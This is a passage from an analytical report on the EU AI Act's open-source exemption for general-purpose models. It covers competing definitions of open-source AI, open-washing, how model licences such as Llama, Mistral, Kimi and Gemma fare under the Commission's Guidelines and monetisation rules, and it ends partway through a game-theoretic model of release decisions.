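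For the first year, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and can now request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July, including rules on how it gets access to models for evaluation.

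Withdrawing a model would do little about weights that people have already downloaded. In any case, the Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers technical dialogue with providers of the most advanced models, and would use formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv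 that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

Providers of openly licensed models must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, so the AI Office could send these questions to both open and closed providers without deciding which were exempt. The office has since turned its attention to safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

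By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the AI Office had tested any developer's claim to the exemption. The Act doesn't require developers to apply for the exemption or register it, so a developer that decides it qualifies just doesn't write the documentation. If the AI Office later disagrees, perhaps because of a clause in the licence, the developer will have been in breach since its duties began and will have to reconstruct records of training and testing that it may never have kept.

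The first case could come from a complaint, since companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened a reporting channel for them. A company that needs information about a model for its own compliance, but gets none because the developer considers itself exempt, would have good reason to use this channel. It is unclear how soon the Office would take up such a case. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

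## Who decides what counts as open source AI?

For now, each developer decides whether its model is open source, though the AI Office or the courts can correct it. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, objects that the AI Act exempts open-source systems without defining them precisely, which gives developers a reason to build "openish" ones. Outside the legislation, a non-profit, several large companies and a group of university researchers have each offered an answer to what counts as open source, and they disagree mostly about training data.

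### Why the software test does not fit

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) explain in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that a licence test was enough for ordinary software for a long time. A program was open source if its author published the source code under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The test worked because source code gives a programmer nearly everything they need. Anyone can read the code of Tern, Marta's home-network library, change a line and rebuild it on a laptop.

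Heron's 70 billion weights are much harder to work with. Nobody can read them to find out why the model gave a particular answer. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, but it doesn't show which documents the developer trained it on. To rebuild Heron, someone would need the training data, the code that prepared them, and weeks on 2,000 specialised chips. Most people could not afford to do this even if the company published all its data and code.

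The legal status of weights is also less certain than that of code. An open-source licence relies on copyright, which clearly protects code written by a person. Weights are produced by an automated calculation, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. *Open Source AI* (Emanuilov and Suksi, 2023), an EU-funded policy brief, treats AI as "hybrid intellectual property". If copyright does not cover weights, a licence might bind only people who agreed to it as a contract, and someone who got the files from a third party could perhaps ignore its conditions. A licence-based exemption would then depend on a document with little legal force.

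### The OSI's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, and its board approved the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 (OSAID) in October 2024. According to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, an open-source AI system must give unrestricted access to its weights, the code for building and training it, the code for creating the dataset, and the complete training data. A developer that cannot distribute the data may instead provide "data information" detailed enough for others to reproduce it.

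Suppose Heron's developer trained the model partly on a newspaper archive that it had licensed but could not share. Heron would still be open source under the OSAID if the company named the archive, said where others can buy access, and published the code that filtered and prepared the articles. Saying only that it had used "public and licensed sources" would not be enough.

The OSI wants a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI system is open source. Stefano Maffulli, who led the organisation at the time, compared the definition to a gate: the operating systems Linux and BSD have quite different licences, but both get through. A yes-or-no definition suits a law that has to either exempt a developer or not.

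Jordan Maris, who represents the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in Brussels, reports having created the AI Act's open-source exemption in an earlier EU job. In a forum discussion of the OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Maris explained why the definition of open source AI doesn't require developers to release the training data itself. Lawmakers repeatedly pointed out that some datasets contain personal information and that an artwork can have different licences in different countries. If developers had to publish all their data, one copyrighted image included by accident could make every model trained on that dataset proprietary and give each developer new duties under the AI Act.

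Maris was answering Mark Dingemanse, one of the two Radboud University researchers who wrote the 2024 paper, who had complained that the OSI had weakened the definition. Maris added that describing a dataset well enough for others to rebuild it is so laborious that publishing the data is almost always easier, and knew of no model that met the OSAID without publishing its data. The definition accepts data that others can obtain for a fee and data that must stay private, and Dingemanse still saw "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance" in both categories. Dingemanse expected developers to generally comply in whichever way involved the least work and legal exposure.

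Maris is probably right about developers who comply honestly. Dingemanse worries about those who write a thin description of their training data, call it adequate and leave a regulator to prove otherwise. Requiring the data itself would be easier to enforce, because an official can check whether the files are there. But it would stop a model trained on hospital records from counting as open source, however candid its developer was about them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that outsiders should inspect some data in private, for instance where a dataset may contain images of child abuse.

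### Weights alone, and open-washing

Many developers call a model open source if people can download its weights. Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and Mistral and Alibaba have used the term the same way. Meta took part in drafting the OSAID but rejected the result. A Meta spokesperson said there was no single definition of open source AI and older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models.

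Maris admits that this position appeals to lawmakers because it removes all their difficulties with training data. It also makes some practical sense, since weights are what most people download and modify. But the Open Source Initiative argues that someone with only the weights cannot fully study a model or check why it produced an output, and can modify it only to a degree. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call the weights a system's "most inscrutable" part.

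Critics accuse companies of open-washing when they present a model as open source but withhold components or rights that the term implies. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe a common method, which they call release by blogpost. A company announces an "open source" model with tables of benchmark results that look scientific, but it publishes no peer-reviewed paper and says little about the training data. They think the practice draws funding away from smaller projects that make the effort to be open, and misleads researchers who expect to be able to examine a model's components.

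A claim that an AI product is open source does not have to involve model weights. In July 2025 Proton, a European company known for private email, launched an AI assistant called Lumo and advertised its code as fully open source. Dingemanse (2025) points out that Proton said Lumo was based on open-source language models without saying which ones.

### Scoring openness by degrees

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reject the idea of a gate. A system has many parts, they argue, and a developer can open each of them fully, partly or not at all. They score 14 dimensions in three groups:

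- Availability: the source code, the training data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.
- Documentation: of the code and the architecture, plus a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a standard summary of the model) and a datasheet (an account of how the developer collected and selected the data).
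- Access: a packaged software release, an API through which other programs can use the model, and the licence.

A system gets 1 point for each dimension that is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed, so the maximum is 14. The researchers searched the web for systems that their makers advertised as open, and found 40 text generators and 6 image generators. They relied only on what the makers had published. Anyone can propose a score with a link to the evidence, and an expert reviews it before it appears. Image generators usually have no instruction tuning, so the researchers replaced the two dimensions that cover it with watermarking and the filtering of users' prompts.

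Three text generators came close to full openness: Ai2's OLMo Instruct, BigScience's BloomZ and LLM360's AmberChat. Roughly the bottom third offered little beyond their weights, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT, which the researchers included as a closed comparison. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere all ranked low. Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out for its openness. Outside researchers were able to audit its training data, and they found legal problems and disturbing content.

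The scores measure differences like those between BloomZ and Llama 2. BigScience published BloomZ's training code, described its data in detail and had several papers peer-reviewed, including one on the model's carbon footprint. Meta shared only the scripts for running Llama 2. It described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and did not release the more than one million human comparisons it had used for fine-tuning. Users also had to fill in a form to get the weights. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was no more open than Llama 2.

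The number of text generators that look open depends heavily on the criterion. Almost half would look open if downloadable weights were the only criterion, but only a handful would if it were instruction tuning.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that the draft AI Act of February 2024, by giving the term "open source" legal weight, would make the label attractive to any company that wanted to avoid documentation. They expected companies to lobby for the dimensions of openness that are easiest to satisfy, and above all for a test based on the licence alone, which would let them put an open licence on the weights and disclose nothing else. They also expected lobbying over the "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data that the Act still required. They compared this with fair-trade coffee, where standards weakened after multinationals adopted the label.

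Maris's account supports part of the prediction. Maris says that before the OSI published its definition, "a certain big tech company" had offered lawmakers its own, under which open weights were enough to count as open source. Maris spent the next five months presenting the OSI's definition to the same lawmakers, so is not a neutral witness.

A score would not end the lobbying either. With equal weights, publishing a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as releasing all of the base model's training data, so a developer could raise its score by meeting the easier criteria. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that regulators could weight the dimensions differently and set a cutoff, but companies could then lobby over the 14 weights and the cutoff. The researchers also acknowledge that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial, because developers combine and edit huge datasets in ways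 that outsiders can hardly retrace.

### The rankings in 2026

The project now runs as the European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University. Its ranking of 27 August 2026 covers more than 120 systems. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, is in the top group with BLOOMZ, Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models are around the middle. Google's Gemma, Llama 4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 are in the lower third, Alibaba's Qwen is close to the bottom, and Lumo is last.

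Big companies sometimes score well. Meta's small MobileLLM and its speech-recognition model are in the top fifth, well above every version of Llama. A company's record is therefore a poor guide to its next model, and a regulator would have to judge each release separately.

The European Open Source AI Index has also moved closer to the OSI on licences. In 2024 the researchers gave full marks for "responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses, as well as for OSI-approved ones. By July 2025 the Index's only licence criterion was whether OSI-approved licences covered the whole project. BLOOMZ, whose weights have a responsible AI licence, still ranks near the top because licensing is only one of 14 dimensions.

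Other organisations grade models too. The Linux Foundation sorts them into three tiers, according to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its own points system and found no model that earned full marks.

### The letter of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in a letter titled *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), which the OSI hosts on its website. Birgit Sippel, a Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová, a Green, head the list of signatories, which runs from the Left to the centre-right. The list includes Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the AI Act.

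The letter's signatories accuse "a handful of very large AI companies", naming Meta, of claiming to be open source while restricting use. They object that Meta forbade people to train other AI systems with Llama and required anyone whose Llama-based product became very successful to negotiate a special licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* explains that Llama 2's licence had both restrictions, and that the second applied above 700 million monthly users.

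They also complained in the letter that companies were withholding code and information on training data. Parliament had exempted open-source developers on the understanding that the businesses using their systems would comply instead. They argued that a small firm cannot comply if it has no way of assessing the model for bias, copyright problems or personal data.

The signatories asked the Commission to clarify that such systems are not open source under the Act. They also wanted it to consider issuing guidance and to follow international work on a definition, and they linked to the OSI's.

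The Commission does not seem to have published a reply, but the Guidelines came out three months later. They rule out licences with restrictions like Llama's and do not require developers to publish their training data or the "data information" that the OSI asks for. The signatories got most of what they wanted on licences and little on data. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the Commission.

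### The OSI in autumn 2026

By 2026 some politicians wanted to restrict open-weight models, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was defending models that it does not consider open source. Its executive director, Duane O'Brien, warned in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* that restrictions would hurt start-ups and small teams first. The OSI's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), published on 15 September, backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. The next day the OSI published the article arguing that weights alone give people only some of the four freedoms.

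These positions are compatible when the question is whether people should be allowed to publish weights. They are harder to reconcile when a law gives a benefit only to "open source" models, because the OSI's definition would exclude most of the models the OSI is defending.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has not changed its definition of open source AI, and its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December. On 21 October it held a meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's impact and how to apply it. The OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes this meeting as the first in a series on the definition's future.

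### Which models would be exempt

The table applies four possible tests to six well-known models. It leaves out the AI Act's other conditions, such as the rule on monetisation. The last column shows the result if a regulator exempted the top quarter of the European index.

| Model | Weights anyone can download | Weights under a free licence | OSAID 1.0 | Top quarter of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
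| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| BLOOMZ (BigScience) | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Mistral Large 3 | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have the most to lose from a stricter definition. Their free licences pass a licence test, but to meet the OSAID they would also have to publish their training code and describe their training data. BigScience disclosed far more than any of them but fails the licence test because its licence restricts harmful uses.

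A test that required release of the training data itself would give the same results as the OSAID for all six models. It would change the result for Heron because of its newspaper archive, but Maris's remark suggests that such cases are rare. The dispute between the OSI and its stricter critics therefore affects few current models, but using either of their definitions instead of a licence test would change the result for many.

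Half of the ten most used models in a Mozilla report have an OSI-approved licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which adds that this does not mean they meet the OSAID. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the OSI asks for. But Mozilla does praise the Swiss consortium behind a national model for releasing the model's weights, data and training code.

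The definition of open source AI may not matter for the most capable open-weight models, because a model with systemic risk gets no exemption even if its developer has published all the training data.

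## Which model licences and business models qualify?

In paragraphs 76 to 92 of the Guidelines, the European Commission explains the three conditions a developer must meet to use the AI Act's exemption for a general-purpose model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must not monetise the model. The weights must be public, along with information on the model's architecture and use. None of these conditions concerns the training data, so the terms of the licence can matter more to whether a model qualifies than the dispute between the OSI and its critics over training data.

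### What the licence must allow

The European Commission defines the four rights separately, and a licence must grant all four to qualify. Access means that anyone interested can get the model without paying. The developer may verify users' identities for safety or security reasons, provided that it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Heron's developer could ask people to prove their identity before downloading the weights, but it could not refuse them because they come from Brazil.

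The right to use a model means that the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. People must also be free to modify the model and to share the original or their own version. A licence may still require credit or be copyleft. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* that a licence can also let people release their modified versions under closed terms. Heron would still qualify if a company fine-tuned it, sold the result and published nothing.

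The European Commission gives four examples of clauses that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a restriction that begins above a certain number of users, such as having to request a further licence
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

### Licences with commercial limits

The Apache 2.0 and MIT software licences easily qualify. Both let people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, and mainly require them to keep the legal notices. The French developer Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 (*Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025), and DeepSeek's R1 has the MIT licence. Google used to publish its Gemma models under its own terms, which the news site Techzine describes as more restrictive, but it switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Google's *Gemma 4*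 (2026) mentions the licence's "well-understood terms" as an advantage for developers.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not qualify because it keeps the 700-million-user clause from Llama 2. Very few companies have that many users, but the Commission makes no allowance for restrictions that affect only a few. Meta also sets conditions for everyone else. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License*, whose terms are similar to Llama 4's, requires all users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy and anyone who releases a model built with Llama to begin its name with "Llama". The acceptable use policy for Llama 4 denies rights to people and companies based in the EU, which would probably disqualify the licence by itself.

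Meta's newest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, has a different licence. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence's commercial terms as "limited" and says they let "many developers" use the model for free. If other developers have to pay or ask permission, this licence does not qualify either.

Mistral has changed its terms several times. It released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 under a research licence. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, noted that the licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, and that businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid API. Mistral later released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, then Medium 3.5 in April 2026 under what it calls a modified MIT licence. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* starts like the ordinary one, but it gives no rights to anyone whose company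 or employer had revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. Read literally, it bars a nurse who works for a large hospital group from running the model at home. The limit also applies to versions modified by others. These revenue exceptions disqualify the licence, although Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* calls it an "open-source license" with exceptions for companies with large revenue.

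Mistral published the weights of its successor, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026 under another different licence. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI site, companies of any size can use the model internally or build it into products they sell. But companies need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use if they run a "model as a service" business, which means giving customers access to a hosted model with meaningful control over its inputs. KIberblick finds it unclear when customers who can type freely into a product have "meaningful control". Wherever the boundary lies, the licence requires some companies to get the kind of separate commercial permission that the Commission rules out.

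The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a similar change. In July 2025, it added a paragraph to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 that requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the licence for its 2026 model, keeps this requirement. It also requires any company that runs a model-as-a-service business to reach an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group had more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The K3 licence therefore does not qualify, though Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 open-weight rather than open source.

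Kimi K2 is harder to judge. Moonshot's clause doesn't forbid any use or require payment, and the Commission lets licences require credit to the developer. But the clause applies only above a certain size, and putting a name on the screen of a popular app is a bigger demand than keeping a notice in a file. K2 probably still qualifies, because the Commission's example of an unacceptable threshold requires large users to get a further licence, and K2's does not.

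### Restrictions on harmful use

In paragraph 80 of the Guidelines, the European Commission accepts only those limits on use that ensure attribution and sharing on comparable terms. In paragraph 84, it also allows developers to add specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the licence still generally permits use for any purpose. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups.

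If Heron's developer forbade all military use, an army hospital couldn't use the model to summarise patient notes, so the clause looks too broad. A ban on using Heron to select human targets without a person's approval addresses a more specific danger and has a better chance of being accepted. The Commission gives no worked examples of acceptable safety terms, so a developer has to guess.

The OSI would reject both clauses. Its Open Source Definition does not let a licence restrict the use of a program in any field of activity, such as business or genetic research. One reason for such a rule is that a software product may contain the work of hundreds of authors, and if each could forbid the uses they disliked, a company would have to check hundreds of lists. Another is that fraud is illegal even if a licence doesn't forbid it, and when an activity is legal, it is not obvious why the author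 of a component should decide who may do it.

But if a safety law used the OSI's rule, Heron's developer could lose the exemption by forbidding people to design weapons with the model and regain it by deleting the clause. Some officials also prefer licences with restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) cites PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, which favours very open models whose licence does not allow unethical use.

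Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, are the most common attempt at this. BigScience (2022) adapted the licence it had designed for BLOOM into a general one called Open RAIL-M. It lets people use, change and share a model, but it forbids certain uses, and they must impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to. Its ban on exploiting children would easily satisfy paragraph 84, but it also forbids disparaging other people and giving medical advice. Disparaging a politician does not endanger public safety, and the ban on medical advice makes no exception for a hospital that has tested its system thoroughly.

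The AI Office might reject the whole licence because of one disproportionate item, or it might overlook that item if the rest are reasonable. The Commission's test might admit BigScience's models, which a strict licence test excludes. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models raise the same doubt, since they forbid generating content that "may harm or promote the harm of individuals or a group", a restriction that might cover plenty of satire.

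A developer who relies on paragraph 84 also takes a legal risk. Neither the Act's articles nor Recital 102 mentions safety restrictions, and the Court of Justice could decide that a licence with any limit on use is not free and open-source.

### The licences compared

The table applies the Commission's licence conditions to recent models and to some older ones for comparison. It leaves out monetisation and systemic risk.

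| Licence | Model | Limits on use | Conditions on changing and sharing | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 | None | Keep notices, mark changed files | Yes |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | None | Keep notice | Yes |
| Kimi K2 modified MIT | Kimi K2 | None | Keep notice; very successful products must display the model's name | Probably |
| Open RAIL-M | Various smaller models | List of forbidden uses | Impose the same limits on others | Uncertain |
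| Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | List of prohibited uses | Impose the same limits on others | Uncertain |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Free for "many developers" | Changes allowed | Probably not |
| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | Use policy; further licence above 700 million users | Keep notice; derived models' names begin with "Llama" | No |
| Mistral Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Research and non-commercial use only | Pass on the licence and notice | No |
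| Mistral modified MIT | Mistral Medium 3.5 | No rights above $20 million in monthly revenue | Same limit on modified versions | No |
| Mistral Ecosystem License | Mistral Large 4 | Hosting businesses need a separate licence | Keep notice | No |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses above $20 million a year need an agreement | Keep notice; very successful products must display the model's name | No |

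For some of the largest models the licence may make no difference, because they could be above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, according to KIberblick. If P in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D counts only the parameters used for each token, training would pass the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral had not published its detailed technical report by the end of October. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, so it would need about 54 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

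### Do use restrictions work?

Regulators would have a good reason to exempt licences that forbid harmful uses if those terms prevented much harm, but the available evidence is mostly about how many developers choose such licences. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs, which they define broadly enough to include the Llama terms, accounted for 12.1%, and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5%.

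The researchers say adoption is growing. But they cite an earlier study in which the share of RAILs rose from close to zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. Unless the two studies' counting methods differ, the share has since fallen, even if the number of models with such licences has risen. Some prominent developers have stopped using them. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but not of R1, and Google dropped its own terms for Gemma after the later study appeared. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a RAIL to an open-source licence and then back.

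McDuff and colleagues also put a licence generator online in March 2024, and people had created 308 licences with it by May 2025. Each licence contained ten compulsory clauses, and users could add up to 15 more. Users chose clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware most often, and clauses on activities that risk death or injury least often. The licence type they chose most often was research-only, which the Commission would reject whatever its safety clauses said.

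None of this shows whether people obey the restrictions. According to McDuff and colleagues, tools for finding out are "severely lacking". Developers of open-source software look for licence violations through automated code scans, manual code review and reports from other people. Even if a scan finds Heron in a product, it will probably not show that someone is using the product to write fraudulent emails.

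Researchers are developing fingerprints, which identify a model after others have altered it, and watermarks, which mark the text or images it produces. A watermark might show that the emails came from Heron, but not who sent them. People can also switch off a watermark that a separate program adds. McDuff and colleagues think that developers who cannot trace violations may instead try to make their models perform badly in dangerous areas, which would build the restriction into the weights.

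Even a developer that finds a violation may be unable to stop it. When the study came out in 2025, no court had tested these clauses, and a clause that depends on copyright may be unenforceable if copyright does not protect weights. A use restriction can still influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will do little to stop an anonymous fraudster. Regulators should therefore not count it as a safeguard against serious misuse.

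### What has to be public

The condition on public information is the easiest to meet. The European Commission wants the developer to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, how to integrate it, and the kinds of input and output it handles. A good model card covers much of this. Google DeepMind's card *Gemma 4 31B*, for example, states which versions accept images or audio, gives commands for running the model and links to a technical report.

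Some developers sell access to a model before they release its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, about three weeks before people could download it. Neither licence qualifies for the exemption, but even a developer using Apache 2.0 would have no exemption until it released the weights. The AI Office seems unlikely to pursue anyone over such a short gap.

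### What counts as monetisation

Articles 53 and 54 do not mention monetisation. The condition comes from Recital 103, and the European Commission applies it to more than charging a price. It treats all of these as monetisation:

- letting academics use the model for free while charging for commercial use or for use above a certain scale
- charging for support or other services so closely tied to the model or its security that it would not work or be accessible without them
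- making people buy support, training or maintenance to get the model
- hosting the model exclusively on the developer's own site, where users must pay or see paid advertisements.

Mistral has used a form of dual licensing that charges only commercial users. An older documentation page, Mistral AI's *Model weights*, lists several models under research or "non-production" licences and invites companies to buy a commercial licence. When Mistral introduced the non-production licence, it explained that other companies were building high-margin products with its models, sometimes without contributing to its own success and independence. That complaint is reasonable, but a developer that charges commercial users in this way fails the conditions on both licence and monetisation.

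Many software companies use another kind of dual licensing. They publish a program under a copyleft licence and sell a different licence to customers who want to keep their changes private. Businesses can use the program for free if they accept the copyleft terms, so a model offered this way should qualify. However, the Commission's wording does not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of dual licensing.

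The rule on exclusive hosting adds little, because a developer that keeps its model entirely on its own servers has not published the weights and so already fails another condition. The rule might matter if a developer offered the weights for download only on a page with advertisements.

A developer can also lose the exemption by collecting personal data. The European Commission treats a demand for personal data like a price, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. Heron's developer could verify users' identities to keep out known criminals without losing the exemption, but could not add their email addresses to a marketing list.

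Developers can still earn money from optional extras. The Commission allows paid support, tools and "premium versions of the model with advanced features", as long as people can get the free model and use it fully without paying. It also disregards transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law have fewer than ten staff. The AI Act is less strict about paid support than the Cyber Resilience Act, under which charging more for support than it costs to provide is a sign of commercial activity.

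Security fixes are a difficult case. The Commission lists update systems as a permitted extra, but it counts a paid security service as monetisation if the model would not work without it. Suppose Heron's developer fixed a dangerous fault but gave the new version only to subscribers. The free version would still run, so the developer would probably keep its exemption even though most users would still have the fault.

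### Giving away one model and selling a better one

Suppose the company behind Heron publishes it under Apache 2.0 with full instructions. The company then trains the model further on examples written by paid experts, calls the result Heron Pro, keeps the new weights private and charges businesses for API access. Heron meets all three conditions because its licence has no disqualifying clause, its weights and documentation are public, and nobody has to buy Pro to use Heron.

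Heron Pro does not qualify, because customers have to pay for it and cannot download it. The company therefore has the same duties for Pro as the provider of any other closed model. Because Pro was developed from Heron, its technical documentation has to cover Heron's training as well, so Heron's exemption saves the company little work. It would save more if the company had trained Pro from scratch.

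It is also unclear whether these count as two models. In the Guidelines, the European Commission treats further training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. On that view, the company has released one version of a model openly and sold another. The Commission does not explain how the exemption applies in that case, so a cautious company would claim it only for the version that people can download.

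The next table shows how changes to this arrangement would affect the exemption for Heron.

| What the company does | Does Heron keep the exemption? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sells optional technical support at a profit | Yes | People can use Heron without it |
| Requires cloud companies to buy a licence before hosting Heron | No | Separate licence for a commercial use |
| Leaves a file needed to run Heron out of the download and sells it | No | The free model does not work by itself |
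| Makes people give a phone number and uses it for advertising | No | Personal data serve as a price |
| Gives improved versions to Pro customers only | Probably | The original is still free and usable |

According to Google's *Gemma 4*, the company similarly built the free Gemma 4 models from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, a closed model that it sells. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has also published Muse Spark Open while keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed.

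Moonshot sells access to a model whose weights it also gives away, so its competitors can host the model too. Willison noted that when Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A clause that makes large hosts negotiate with Moonshot protects its income, but it also disqualifies the licence from the exemption. Google can afford to let anyone host Gemma because it earns its money from Gemini. The exemption therefore suits companies that sell a better closed model more than it suits companies that publish their best model.

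## How large must an exemption be to change a release decision?

An exemption changes a company's decision only if the duties it lifts cost more than the company would lose by releasing its model openly. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treat this comparison as a game between two firms, with the AI Act's exemption in mind. Their equations give a rough idea of how much the exemption would have to be worth to change a company's decision.

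### The players and their payoffs

One firm, the maker, has already trained a general-purpose model. The other, the fine-tuner, adapts it to a particular job, such as reading X-rays, and the finished product earns revenue. A regulator announces the rule in advance. The firms then bargain over how to divide the revenue, the maker decides how open to make the model, and the fine-tuner decides how much to improve it.

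| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ω | How open the model is, from 0 (not released at all) to 1 (everything public, no restrictions on use) |
| θ | The openness at which the law counts the model as open source |
| p | The regulatory cost to the maker if ω is below θ |
| α₀ | The model's performance before fine-tuning |
| α₁ | Its performance after fine-tuning |
| δ | The maker's share of the revenue from a closed model |
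| ε | What the maker gains in reputation from an open model, per unit of performance |
| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of performance |

A closed model that customers can use only through the maker's servers has an ω just above 0. For simplicity, revenue equals α₁, so a product that performs twice as well earns twice as much. The maker's payoff is

U(maker) = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

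where the maker pays p only if ω is below θ. The first term is income. As the maker opens the model, it loses its share of the revenue and gains reputation instead. The second term is the cost of preparing a release, including documentation and safety work, which rises with both openness and performance. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, which falls as they start to run it themselves.

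The fine-tuner's payoff is

U(fine-tuner) = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The fine-tuner receives the rest of the revenue and bears the rest of the running costs. The middle term is the cost of improving the model. Because the improvement is squared, each further gain costs more than the last. This cost is also divided by ω, so a nearly closed model is almost impossible to improve.

To find the fine-tuner's best choice, differentiate its payoff with respect to α₁ and set the result to zero:

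1 − δ(1 − ω) − 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω − cω = 0

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The fine-tuner's improvement, α₁ − α₀, does not depend on how good the model was to begin with, so it makes a much bigger difference to a weak model than to a strong one.

The fine-tuner takes part only if it can cover its costs. It always can when δ is larger than c, as in the example below. The condition printed in the paper has the inequality reversed for that case.

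### When the maker is indifferent

Suppose the maker is choosing between keeping the model almost closed and opening it just enough to reach θ. If it stays closed, it gets (δ − c)α₁ − p. The two options are equally good when

(δ − c)α₁ − p = [εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ)

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

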